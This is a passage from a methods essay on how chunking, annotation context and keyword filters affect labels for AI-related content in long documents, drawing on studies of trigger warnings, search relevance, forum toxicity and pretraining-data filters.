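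With human annotators, as with a classifier, longer articles get more false labels under the any-chunk rule, which labels a whole article if any chunk gets the label. Accepting a label when only one of three annotators votes for it can nearly triple the rate of false labels per paragraph. Longer articles also tend to contain more genuine mentions. Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. If AI articles also came to contain more paragraphs about AI over those years, some of the rise could come from length. Counting concerns per AI paragraph would separate the effect of length from a real rise in concern.

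### How much of an "AI article" is about AI

Fast and Horvitz measured public interest in AI by counting the articles with at least one relevant paragraph. This method counts the hospital article and a full-page profile of a chatbot equally.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles published between 2018 and mid-2024. Each contained at least one term from a list that included "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "big data". Because newspaper articles often cover several subjects, the researchers kept only the text within two sentences of a listed term, which cut the average length from 789 words to 84.

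That is about 11% of the text, close to the 10% AI share of the invented hospital article. Across the collection, the "AI articles" contain roughly 293 million words, of which about 31 million are near a listed AI term. Repeating these articles in full to give a model more text about AI would add more than eight other words for each word near a listed AI term.

Anthis and colleagues used the shortened texts to build topic models, which find groups of words that people use in similar ways. When they repeated the analysis on complete articles, the results were similar but included fewer topics specific to AI, as one would expect if the rest of each article dilutes the part about AI. They report the comparison in a single sentence without counts, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

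The true average AI share could be higher or lower than 11%, because a keyword window can include text that isn't about AI and miss text that is. A window around a passing mention of a chatbot also keeps up to four neighbouring sentences, whatever they are about. In the motor-repair thread, where posts are short, these could include part of the next post, about spark plugs. If the novel named its robot once and then wrote only of "it" or "the guard", a window of this size would keep just five sentences of the 3,000-token scene. To measure the true share, someone would have to mark where passages about AI begin and end in a sample of articles.

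### From warnings on whole stories to labels on passages

Trigger warnings on fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters) are ready-made document labels. Many writers put them at the top of a story to warn readers of content such as violence or racism. The warnings apply to the whole story, which may be as long as a book, and don't mark where the disturbing part is.

Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, studied whether people can identify the parts of a text that call for a warning. This is the same difficulty that the fishing-town novel poses, though the study is not about AI. They collected 4,135 five-sentence passages, each about 88 words long, and paired each with one of eight warnings: violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny or ableism. Three annotators then decided whether the passage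 needed that warning.

They did not use paragraphs, which had suited the New York Times, because the stories' paragraphs vary greatly in length and a single line of dialogue is often its own paragraph. Single sentences were too short, since readers often need the surrounding ones to understand them.

Even on five-sentence passages, the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and ranged from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. No annotator wanted a warning on 54% of the passages, one did on 23%, two did on 15% and all three did on 9%. Labelling a passage positive when at least one annotator wants a warning therefore produces about twice as many positives as requiring a majority.

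Much of the disagreement concerned mild or indirect cases. One of three annotators wanted an ableism warning on a description of a frail man in a wheelchair. All three rejected a death warning for a passage that mentions a cadaver missing from an anatomy class. Labellers of AI text would face the same kind of borderline case when a robot stands in the background of a scene and does little.

These percentages describe passages found by keyword search, and they would be very different for passages drawn at random from the stories. The researchers used a search because disturbing passages are rare in long works. Their annotators averaged 33 seconds per passage, so having three of them check every passage of a 100,000-token novel for one warning would take about 23 hours of work in total. Instead, the researchers had a language model suggest keywords for each warning, searched for stories that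 matched, and took the first sentence in each story that contained a keyword, plus two sentences on either side. They worked down the search results until the first annotator had marked about 100 passages positive for each warning.

This procedure produces many examples for training a classifier but provides little information about whole works. With one passage per story, researchers can't tell whether the writer added a warning because of one terrible scene, many mild ones or the general mood. A story whose passage received no votes might contain a massacre ten chapters later. The search also misses scenes that avoid the listed words, as Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge. To learn how passage labels relate to a story's label, researchers would need annotators to read some stories in full, or at least to label random passages from each.

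### Whether one relevant passage makes a relevant document

Search-engine researchers have collected labels for both passages and documents on a large scale. Their annotators judge whether a text answers a query, so the results are more relevant to deciding whether a text is about AI than to deciding how it portrays AI.

Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*, took 1,990 query-document pairs that experts had graded highly relevant or perfect for TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. They split the documents into snippets of up to 130 words, with at most 30 snippets per document, and had computer science students label each snippet's relevance to the query. Of the 24,197 snippets, 82% were not relevant. An average document had about 12 snippets, of which two were relevant.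 Copying a document's label to each of its snippets would thus have been wrong about four times in five, even for these highly rated documents.

Documents the experts had graded perfect also contained only slightly more relevant snippets than those they had graded highly relevant. The students agreed well on whether a snippet was relevant, but less well on which of four grades to give it, so some of this may be noise.

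Inferring a document's label from its passages works better, but how well depends on the question. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used separate judgments of passages and documents for the same queries, both on scales from 0 to 3. They compared each document's grade with that of its highest-graded passage. The two matched for 61% of 4,282 documents. The passage grade was too high for 17% and too low for 22%. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.47.

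Regrouping their counts shows where the best-passage rule succeeds:

| Best judged passage | Documents | Document at least slightly relevant | Document "dedicated to the query" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains some answer (grade 2 or 3) | 1,699 | 96% | 36% |
| Contains no answer (grade 0 or 1) | 2,583 | 50% | 6% |

If a passage answers a query, its document almost always contains something relevant, but only about a third of such documents are dedicated to the query. The any-chunk rule should likewise be good at finding documents that mention AI but poor at picking out those that are about AI.

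The 50% in the second row is partly a result of how the data were built. The collection had about 12 passages per document and the assessors judged only some of them, so they may not have read a better passage. The scales also differ. A passage that is on the subject but answers nothing gets a 1 and counts as irrelevant, while a document needs only minimal useful information to count as relevant. Because the judgments were independent, some of the disagreement would have occurred even if both sets had covered the same text.

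Errors on individual documents mattered less when Craswell and colleagues used the labels to rank search systems. On documents with both kinds of label, the two sets of labels produced much more similar rankings than one might expect from the kappa. Labels inferred from passages can therefore be useful for comparing two filters even when they are too unreliable for deciding whether to keep a particular book.

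People seem to judge a document by more than its best passage. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating passage-level relevance and its role in document-level relevance judgment*, found a strong correlation between a document's relevance and the proportions of its passages at different levels of relevance. The position and length of passages also mattered, and their order may have too. The documents were Chinese news articles, and according to Hofstätter and colleagues, the first passage was a very strong indicator of relevance. If readers treat AI coverage the same way, the X-ray paragraph would influence their label for the hospital article more if it came first than if it came last, a difference that an average of chunk scores ignores.

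Hofstätter and colleagues also found a sign that cutting a text affects how people read what is left. The students highlighted the relevant words in each snippet, and they chose fewer from the first and last tenths. For half of the readings, the researchers had cut the snippet in the middle and swapped the halves, which moved the middle words to the edges. The students highlighted those words less often there than in their original position. The researchers suspect that the students lacked context at the edges, and planned to show neighbouring sentences in future.

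### Reading a post without its thread

Forum studies test the effect of missing context more directly, because annotators can judge the same post with and without the surrounding conversation. The results of four such studies differ widely on how often the missing context matters.

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) had two separate groups of workers judge whether each of 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. One group also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) did the same with 10,000 online comments, showing one group the post before each comment as well. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) had workers label 6,846 Reddit replies as hate,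 opposition to hate, or neither. *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)* (Wallace, Choe and colleagues, 2014) asked three students to identify irony on Reddit and let them request more context.

| Study | Texts compared | Labels that changed with context |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random comments | 5.2% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random comments | 5.3% |
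| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 replies from conversations with hate words | over a third |
| Wallace and colleagues | comments for which a student requested context | about a quarter |

The 5% figures may understate how much context matters for toxic comments, because most random comments are harmless with or without it. In the Wikipedia study, workers without context labelled 11 of the 250 comments toxic and workers with context labelled 16. Nine comments gained the label with context and four lost it, so only seven had it both times. If the labels given in context are taken as correct, workers without context missed more than half of the toxic comments (44% recall, 64% precision), even though 95% of all labels matched. The counts are small, and some labels would have changed between two groups of workers anyway. Passages about AI are also rare in most corpora, so a study of their labels should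 report the changes among those passages separately.

Context can make annotators more or less likely to label a text toxic, so no simple correction is available. On balance, it led annotators to rate the Wikipedia comments as more toxic. In the larger study by Xenos and colleagues, seeing the previous post lowered the share of annotators who called a post toxic for 24.3% of posts, raised it for 9.6% and left it unchanged for 66.1%. Many of these shifts were small, and some are probably due to chance, since ten people judged each post without context and only five judged it with context.

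### Quotation, rebuttal, irony and plot

A quotation can look like the writer's own statement. Xenos and colleagues give the example of a post that reads "Keep the hell out", which seems abusive until you see that the previous post asked for the title of a film. They do not count how often quotations cause trouble. In a thread about science fiction, a post that only quotes a robot's threat from a film would pose the same problem. "Hostile" is a fair label for the words, but it does not show what the poster thinks of AI.

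Annotators often fail to recognise a rebuttal when they can't see the text it answers. Yu and colleagues found that, of the replies workers labelled as opposing hate when shown the context, only 26% got the same label without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. Hateful replies kept their label 57% of the time and neutral ones 82%. In one example, somebody describes an unpleasant thing they would like to do to a woman's mailbox, and the reply expresses sympathy for the mail carrier. Read alone, the reply looks like a neutral remark about the mail.

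The paper's discussion describes these changes in the opposite direction, but the percentages in its table add up to 100 for each label given in context. Its abstract also says that judgments changed for most comments, whereas the table implies a little over a third. Different workers labelled the two versions, and the researchers had searched for conversations containing hate words, so the rate would be lower on an ordinary forum. Even so, labellers without context could plausibly miss many rebuttals in text about AI too. For example, someone might mock a prediction of robot rebellion by replying "Sure, and my toaster is plotting against me", but a labeller who saw only the reply might take it for a joke about kitchen appliances.

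The irony study has the best design for separating the effect of context from differences between people, because the same student judged a comment before and after seeing more. Across 3,020 comments, students asked for context on 30% on average, with individual rates from 12% to 56%. They had to make a decision before seeing the context and, by the counts in the paper, then changed about a quarter of these decisions, mostly from ironic to not ironic. The odds that somebody asked for context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one student finally labelled ironic as for the other comments.

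Annotators have less to read if they see context only when they ask for it, but this works only when they notice that something is missing. An annotator might never ask for context on the film title, because it looks like a complete and rude remark.

Annotators who read a whole thread carefully can still choose the wrong label, because the decisive evidence is sometimes elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues describe a comment that praises the Republican senator Ted Cruz for a "talkathon". It appeared in a forum for conservatives, which suggested that the praise was sincere. But the writer had repeatedly mocked Cruz in earlier comments outside the thread, and all three students concluded that the praise was ironic.

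Annotators can also ignore extra text. Pavlopoulos and colleagues first showed workers more of the preceding comments, but the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers then showed only one preceding comment and the discussion title, and asked whether that comment was more or less toxic than the one being judged, so that workers had to read it. Yu and colleagues made workers wait a few seconds before the reply appeared. Annotators of AI passages will probably do better with a few surrounding sentences and a question about them than with a whole chapter that they may skip.

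These studies don't show how a villain's reform later in the plot affects annotators' labels. In the three studies that showed annotators a previous comment, the added text came before the post, whereas a redemption comes after the scene it reinterprets. The fan-fiction annotators saw only two sentences beyond the one with the keyword. The argument for whole-document labels based on the harbour robot and the jealous rival therefore still rests on an invented example.

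A direct test of whether the rest of a story changes how readers label a scene with an AI character would have them label the scene, finish the story, and label the scene again. A second group would label the scene twice without reading on, since people sometimes change their minds on a second look. This would take many hours per label with novels but would be practical with short stories.

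## What classifier comparisons show about chunking

Many classifiers accept only a limited number of tokens. BERT, a small language model that researchers have adapted to many labelling tasks, takes at most 512, or about half a percent of the fishing-town novel. It compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Longformer, a later model designed for long texts, takes 4,096. Today's largest language models can take in the whole novel at once, but cheap classifiers with short inputs are still attractive when a corpus holds billions of documents. Anyone who uses one on a long text has to discard some of the text or split it into chunks.

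Most of the comparisons below report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The comparisons use laws, news, hospital records, fan fiction and abusive posts, and none is about depictions of AI.

### Keeping only part of the text

The method that needs the least compute keeps only the start of the text. If the robot scene is equally likely to be anywhere in the novel, the first 512 tokens have about a 0.5% chance of containing some of it. Keeping the last 512 tokens as well raises the chance to about 1%. Truncation works better on the motor-repair thread because its five AI posts are scattered. If they fall at random, the chance of including at least one is 12% with the first five posts and 23% with the first five and last five.

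Classifiers that read only the start of a document do well on some standard tests. Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) compared six methods on six datasets in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*. BERT, given only the first 512 tokens, beat most of the other methods on political news, newsgroup posts and EU laws. Longformer took about 12 times as long to run as BERT and scored 54.5 on the EU laws, compared with BERT's 73.1.

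Park and colleagues infer that the start of these texts tends to contain the key information. Many of the texts are also short, and only 15% of the newsgroup posts exceed 512 tokens. To make the test harder, the researchers reversed the order of sections in the EU laws, so that the most informative ones came last. BERT's score fell by less than three points, but the average law has only about 700 tokens, so most of it still fit in BERT's input. They also joined pairs of book summaries into single documents, which lowered BERT's score from 58.2 to 52.2. Longformer scored highest on these pairs, with 57.8. BERT given the start of the text plus some randomly chosen sentences reached 56.6, but took twice as long to run as BERT alone.

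*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger loss on hospital discharge summaries. The task was to assign the right diagnosis and procedure codes, about six of 50 possible codes per patient. The table compares those results with results on two other tasks: deciding which articles of a human rights convention a court case concerns, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The newsgroup figures are accuracy and the others are F1, all in percent.

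| Text the classifier read | Hospital summaries | Human rights cases | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 56.1 | 73.5 | 86.1 |
| 512 random tokens | 51.1 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| 512 most distinctive tokens | 55.2 | 72.4 | 86.2 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens, Longformer | 68.2 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens, in segments | 69.5 | 81.1 | 86.3 |

Classifiers that read more text scored almost the same on the newsgroup posts but 12 or 13 points higher on the hospital summaries, though one or two of those points probably come from an extra attention layer. No single method of choosing which 512 tokens to read was best in every case.

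The difference probably comes from where the evidence is. The first lines of a newsgroup post about motorcycles already show its topic, while a single sentence on the third page of a hospital summary can justify a code. More recent work on topics fits this explanation. *Beyond Token Limits* (Sebők, Kovács and colleagues, 2025) sorted laws, speeches and news in five languages into 21 policy areas, such as education and health care. All 40,000 test texts had at least 512 tokens, yet cutting Longformer's input to 512 did not significantly lower its score.

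Benchmarks of this kind are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier detects a fragment in the middle of a text. A classifier can correctly identify the novel's topic as a fishing town from the first page, without reading the part about the robot.

Random samples have a similar problem. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (Cabrera-Diego, 2025) sorted documents into 18 types, such as treaties and witness statements, using chunks of up to 128 tokens. The median F1 over 30 random draws was 0.898 with 62 chunks and 0.871 with 20. But a contract is recognizable as one on nearly every page. Half of the documents had no more than 62 paragraphs, so 62 chunks covered much of a typical document.

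The novel splits into 782 chunks of that size, about 24 of which contain part of the robot scene. A sample of 62 chunks would include at least one of them 87% of the time, and a sample of 20 only 47%. If each post in the thread is one chunk, a sample of 62 would include at least one of the five AI posts 85% of the time, but all five only 0.3% of the time. The thread's portrayal label would then depend on which one or two AI posts were drawn.

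### Violence in fan fiction

Fan fiction is a closer match for the novel, because the stories can be long and a violent scene can come anywhere. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, trained classifiers to predict whether a story's writer had warned readers of graphic violence. BERT read only the first 512 tokens. A support vector machine (SVM), an older method, used the whole story but ignored word order, learning a weight for each of 50,000 words and word pairs. The SVM had a higher F1 than BERT on all four datasets, by between 0.004 and 0.091. Scores ranged from 0.585 (BERT) to 0.798 (SVM).

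The published *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2023) added Longformer and used three new samples, each with equal numbers of violent and non-violent stories. The SVM scored 0.864 to 0.893, Longformer 0.848 to 0.862 and BERT 0.786 to 0.796. Each neural model usually did better than the SVM on stories that fitted within its input limit. The SVM did better on longer stories, probably because the violence sometimes appeared only past that limit.

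This is good evidence against judging a long story by its opening, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the violent stories were also much longer. In the random sample, their median length was 6,773 words, compared with 1,869 for the others. A longer story contains more different words of every kind, so the SVM may have learned partly to recognise length. The most informative words on its list, such as "blood" and "screams", suggest that it also learned to recognise violence.

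Testing on equal numbers of stories with and without a violence warning also inflates the scores. In the random sample, 86% of the stories that the SVM flagged had a warning. Wolska and colleagues estimate that only about 13% of stories on the site are violent. If the SVM made errors at the same rates across the whole site, its precision would fall to about 48%.

For the novel, an SVM of this kind would work much like a keyword search. It records whether a word occurs but not how often, so a single robot scene has the same effect on the entry for "robot" as a whole book of them. The 2022 version also scaled each story's list of words to a standard length, which brings back some dilution because each word or pair counts half as much in a story with four times as many distinct words and word pairs.

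Predicting several kinds of warning at once is harder. In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) used a million stories and 36 warnings, and reached an F1 of only about 0.5. They name very long documents as one of the main difficulties. PAN's *Trigger Detection 2023* (2023), a competition on the same subject, used stories of 50 to 6,000 words, which would have excluded the novel.

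### Fixed and overlapping windows

A program can cut a long text at regular intervals so that a short-input classifier can read all of it. Cutting the novel every 8,192 tokens gives 13 chunks, and the robot scene fills up to 37% of one, as with training sequences of that length. There is also a 37% chance that a boundary cuts the scene in two. If the cut falls in the middle of the scene, the scene makes up only 18% of each of the two chunks.

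Overlapping windows reduce the damage. If a text has N tokens, each window has w, and a new window starts every s tokens (the stride), the number of windows is

⌈(N − w)/s⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the novel, windows of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 512 make 195. Neighbouring windows share w − s tokens, here 512, and a passage no longer than this overlap always falls whole inside some window. The last window to start at or before the passage does so less than one stride earlier, so it still has room for at least w − s tokens of the passage.

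At that setting, the 80-token X-ray paragraph and the 100-token forum posts therefore each appear whole in at least one window. The robot scene is too long for one window, but three or four windows contain only text from the scene. To keep the scene whole, the overlap must be at least 3,000 tokens, as in the third row of the table.

| Windows | Number for the novel | Tokens read | Token comparisons | Scene's share of its best full window | A forum post's share of a full window |
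|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 3% | 0.5% |
| 8,192, no overlap | 13 | 100,000 | 0.8 billion | 18–37% | 1.2% |
| 8,192, stride 5,192 | 19 | 154,000 | 1.3 billion | 37% | 1.2% |
| 1,024, no overlap | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1 billion | 100% | 10% |
| 1,024, stride 512 | 195 | 199,000 | 0.2 billion | 100% | 10% |

The token comparisons counted here are for a model like BERT, which compares every pair of tokens in a window. They are only part of the computation, because much of the model's other work grows with the number of tokens read, which doubles when the stride is half a window. Using more windows also makes a false alarm more likely under the any-chunk rule.

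Dai and colleagues tested segment length and overlap. In their method, a language model turns each segment separately into a list of numbers, two further layers adjust each list using the others, and the program takes the maximum at each position across the lists. Scores on the hospital summaries were best with short segments and began to fall above 128 tokens, while scores on the human rights cases improved with longer segments. Overlapping the segments by a quarter improved scores on both.

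Another of their tests suggests that much of the useful evidence is local. Longformer usually compares each token only with its neighbours. When the researchers shrank that neighbourhood from 512 tokens to 32, F1 on the hospital summaries fell only from 68.5 to 67.9, and training ran almost three times as fast. On texts of 4,096 tokens, the segment method used 8.4 gigabytes of memory with 128-token segments, while Longformer used 12.8 gigabytes with a 128-token neighbourhood.

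A classifier can often recognise a diagnosis by name in a short segment, but a portrayal of AI may depend on more context. For example, a 128-token segment of the robot scene could show only a man running along a harbour wall. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with segments of about 128 tokens, but somebody labelling depictions of AI would have to test several lengths on passages with known labels.

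### Keywords, paragraphs and changes of topic

A program can search a long text for keywords and read only what surrounds them. D'Cruz, Bereder and colleagues (2024) did this with medical reports in *Domain-specific long text classification from sparse relevant information*. Their program keeps only sentences that contain a word from a short list, represents each listed word in the context of its sentence, and combines these representations using learned weights.

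One task was to find a patient's smoking status in a discharge record averaging 874 words, where the evidence might be a single phrase. The keyword method got 90.0% right. BigBird and Longformer, both models for long texts, got 87.5% and 81.3%, and Llama 2 got 82.9%. The test set had only 104 records, so the keyword method's lead over BigBird is about three records.

The same test shows how accuracy can hide a failure to find small passages. A simple word-based classifier got 59.6% right, but a program that answered "unknown" every time would have scored 60.6%, because 63 of the 104 records contained no information about smoking. A filter that never found a robot could score even higher on a corpus in which few books contain one.

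The keyword method's performance depends on its list of terms. A list of ten terms that omitted "smoking" scored 78.8%, and extending it to 20, including "smoking" and "nonsmoker", raised the score to 89.4%. A list of 50 terms scored only slightly lower, at 88.7%. This suggests using a long list for AI too, as long as a second step checks the surrounding text. For the novel, the list would need to include "the guard" or "the machine" as well as "robot", because the program labels any document without a listed word "unknown" without analysing it further.

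That second step matters most for common words. In another task, the program had to decide which side of the colon a tumour was on, but "left" and "right" occur throughout medical reports and often describe something else. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 90.4% when experts also marked the relevant sentences in the training reports. "Intelligence" and "agent" would cause the same problem in a search for AI, since both words are common in spy novels.

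Natural units, such as paragraphs, posts and chapters, avoid arbitrary cuts and match what people label. The scene fills half of its 6,000-token chapter, while each AI post in the thread becomes its own chunk. But in the tests by Dai and colleagues, cutting at paragraphs did not improve scores on the human rights cases and did substantially worse than evenly spaced cuts on the hospital summaries. One likely reason is that the program made every paragraph the same length by truncating long ones and padding short ones. Grouping short paragraphs and subdividing long ones would avoid some of that waste. The tests scored only the final document labels, so they don't show which method better marks where a passage begins and ends.

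A program can also split a text where the topic changes. One common method, which *FreeChunker* (2025) uses as a comparison, turns sentences into embeddings and cuts where neighbouring ones differ most. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026) instead trains a small language model to recognise boundaries, using a large collection of Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's sections have headings and usually cover separate subjects, but scenes in a novel may not. The robot attacks a dock worker at the harbour, so the scene shares boats, ropes and characters with the chapters around it, and a topic splitter might not detect a change. In the thread, a joke about AI might be too short to register as a change of topic.

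*FreeChunker* evaluates chunking by how well a system answers questions about long texts. A system can answer a question from one good chunk even if the others are bad, but a filter has to find every passage about AI. A high score on question answering is therefore weak evidence that the same chunks would work well for labelling.

### One pass with a long-context model

A language model that accepts long inputs can read the whole novel and answer a question about it. This is the only method here that could give the model both the harbour attack and the later twist about the remote control, but the model could still miss the scene.

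Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this with toxic, offensive and hateful posts. They mixed harmful and harmless posts, averaging about 30 tokens each, into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked three models which posts were harmful. They also had the models judge the same posts one at a time.

When the researchers added harmless posts while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and more of their answers were wrong. Dilution therefore occurs even when a model receives the whole text. In 1,500-token lists where a quarter of the posts were harmful, Llama 3 found the most when the harmful posts were in the first third and the fewest when they were in the last. It also recognised open abuse more reliably than implied abuse, which suggests that a subtle remark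 about machines taking over would be easier to miss than a description of a robot attack.

Judging posts one at a time caught more of the harmful ones than judging them in lists, but raised many more false alarms. Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic comments this way, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Qwen 2.5 caught 94%, and 47% of its flags were correct. In the shorter lists, seeing other posts sometimes made the models' judgements more balanced.

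The models were also better at estimating how many posts were harmful than at identifying which ones. A single pass might therefore give a fair estimate of a thread's AI share while marking the wrong posts. That could be good enough for describing a corpus, but not for removing passages from it.

All three models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2024. The strongest current models may do far better on lists of this length, although someone building a corpus of billions of texts may only be able to afford a model of about that size. The lists also had no plot or conversation. A story can make a robot easier to notice by preparing the reader for it, or harder to notice by surrounding it with passages about something else, such as fishing.

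You can also give a large model one chunk at a time even when the whole text would fit. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tests the idea that shorter portions make difficult judgements easier. Its texts are abstracts averaging 180 to 270 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about books. The researchers also found that the models ranked abstracts better when the score was calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word than when the model was asked for a rating. This finding is more useful here because thresholds and averages over chunks need scores of this kind.

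Someone then has to choose among the answers. *ChunkRank* (2026), a toolkit that cuts text to fit a chosen model, takes the first non-empty answer by default. This is reasonable for a question with one answer, such as the date of a contract. But if the same rule were used to label how the thread portrays AI, the label would be whatever the first AI post expressed, and the other four posts would have no effect.

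### Splitting a forum thread into posts

The numbered lists of short posts resemble a forum thread, but real threads have quotations, replies and a web page around them. The comparisons above don't test how to handle these, so the examples below are based on arithmetic and on how forums work.

Splitting the motor-repair thread by post, the obvious unit, produces 200 chunks and gives each of the five AI posts its own label. This uses no more tokens than a single pass, and each AI post fills its whole chunk instead of at most a tenth of a 1,024-token window.

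Quoted text needs separate treatment. Suppose three later posts each quote one of the AI posts in full. The thread gains 300 tokens about AI, and its AI share rises from 2.5% to 3.9%, although nobody has written anything new about AI. A classifier would probably flag eight posts instead of five. It might also label a reply "favourable" because the reply quotes praise of the chatbot, even if it then mocks that praise. To avoid both errors, a program can count each quotation once, where it first appeared, and score only the reply's new words, with the quotation as context.

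This is easier with the original web page than with plain text, because forum software often marks quotations in the page's code. With plain text, a program may have to guess where a quotation ends. Cabrera-Diego similarly used the code of the legal documents, cutting them at the marks for paragraphs and list items.

Reply order affects every method that depends on position. A reply can come 40 posts after the one it answers, which is about 4,000 tokens in this thread. No 1,024-token window would contain both posts, however much the windows overlap. If the forum records which post each reply answers, a program can put that post in front of the reply before scoring the reply. This raises the tokens read for the thread from 20,000 to about 40,000, the same increase as a stride of half a window. The added text is the context that human annotators of forum posts were most likely to need, for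 example when a reply rejects something in the earlier post.

Some sites also sort replies by popularity instead of date. A thread saved twice could then have different posts in its first 512 tokens and receive different labels, even though both copies contain the same posts.

Page furniture is the text outside the conversation, such as menus, advertisements, signatures and links to other threads. Suppose the thread runs over ten pages and each carries a 20-token advertisement for an AI fishing assistant. The AI share rises to 3.5%, and the any-chunk rule could flag every thread on the site, even those in which nobody mentions AI. A program can remove most page furniture before scoring by deleting blocks that recur across many pages of the same site. Signatures are harder to remove because each appears only under its owner's posts. A member whose signature quotes a robot from a film could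 make 30 posts about spark plugs look like posts about AI.

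## How existing pipelines treat long documents

Published pipelines process hundreds of millions of documents. Most judge a long text by a few words, its highest-scoring chunk or a sample of it, then keep or delete the whole text. Only the first filter below detects text about AI. The others detect biology, obscenity, educational value or badly extracted text.

### A keyword filter for text about AI

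To train a model on a corpus with little AI text in it, Tice and colleagues compiled 685 search terms and matched them against the full text of every document. The filter removes a document if it contains any one of 221 terms. These are 32 names of fictional machines such as "HAL 9000", nine names of AI labs such as "OpenAI", 29 names of AI safety organisations and 151 general terms such as "LLM". The filter also removes a document if it contains, anywhere in the text, both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 mostly threatening words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

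The filter deletes all 100,000 tokens of the fishing-town novel because the robot scene supplies the entity word and any mention of a dangerous sea supplies the other word in the pair. It would also delete a version without that scene if one character "ate like a robot". It deletes the whole motor-repair thread, including the two posts that praise the chatbot, if one post mentions AI and another, 150 posts later, calls a fuel leak dangerous.

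Some terms can cause false matches even in short texts. The general AI terms include "transformer", which can also mean a piece of electrical equipment. The threatening words include "goals", so a report on a school's football season could match if it also mentioned a robot club.

The researchers tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents, 230 of which showed misaligned AI or some other nonhuman intelligence in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and the finished list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. But catching every document in the tuning set doesn't show how many the filter misses elsewhere. The labelled documents also came mainly from the forum LessWrong, a collection of AI safety literature, and web pages containing science-fiction terms, so a story that avoids the usual words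 would probably not have been among them.

Longer documents are no more likely to be missed in this way, because the search covers every word, but they are more likely to be flagged wrongly, as the earlier calculation for paired keywords showed. Neither the paper's section on filtering nor its appendix breaks the flagged documents down by length or reports the filter's precision, so readers can't tell how much of the 9.30% consists of books and threads that mention a robot only once in passing.

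It is also unclear whether the percentages count documents or tokens. The paper lists 453.5 billion unique tokens in the filtered pretraining corpus of 500 billion. That is 9.3% fewer, which suggests that the percentages count tokens. For midtraining, it lists 46.6 billion unique tokens out of 50 billion, or 6.8% fewer, which doesn't match the 7.88%. If the 7.88% counts documents, the flagged ones were slightly shorter than average, whereas the arithmetic implies they should be longer. An error in one of the figures is at least as likely.

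One example in the appendix shows how a short passage can cause a filter to remove the text around it. The document is part of a podcast transcript followed by a reading-comprehension question. About 180 words advertise a free course on professional networking. The interview then resumes with a 35-word remark that humans and an equally intelligent species would fight until one side lost. The question asks for the name of the course. The filter removed the whole document, although the remark makes up about 15% of it.

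The remark, as printed, doesn't mention AI. The appendix describes it as a reference to conflict between humans and AIs, which may be clear from the rest of the interview. In a separate check, the language model GPT-5.1 also marked the document for removal. Even a model that can interpret the text has this problem if it must give a single verdict covering an advertisement, a remark and a quiz question.

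Another example opens with praise for AI that can diagnose cancer, then calls badly applied AI a "dangerous snake oil". A search for negative words can't distinguish this essay from a purely hostile one. That mattered little here, because the aim was to remove nearly all discussion of AI. Someone who used the same search to delete only hostile portrayals would also delete many favourable ones.

Tice and colleagues chose to trade precision for recall, and they write that the method is probably unsuitable for production training. They replaced the removed documents by repeating randomly chosen ones that had passed the filter. The filtered corpus therefore has less AI text, but it also has more repetition and less of the science, software and military writing that happened to match the filter. A comparison between models trained on the filtered and unfiltered corpora measures the combined effect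 of all these changes.

### Deleting a page for one word

Filters that delete a whole page for a single match predate the interest in portrayals of AI. C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 web crawl, left out every page containing any word on a public list of obscene words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the missing pages and found that the list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A word on such a list can be an insult in one text and ordinary vocabulary in another, such as writing about sexual orientation, but a rule that needs only one match removes both.

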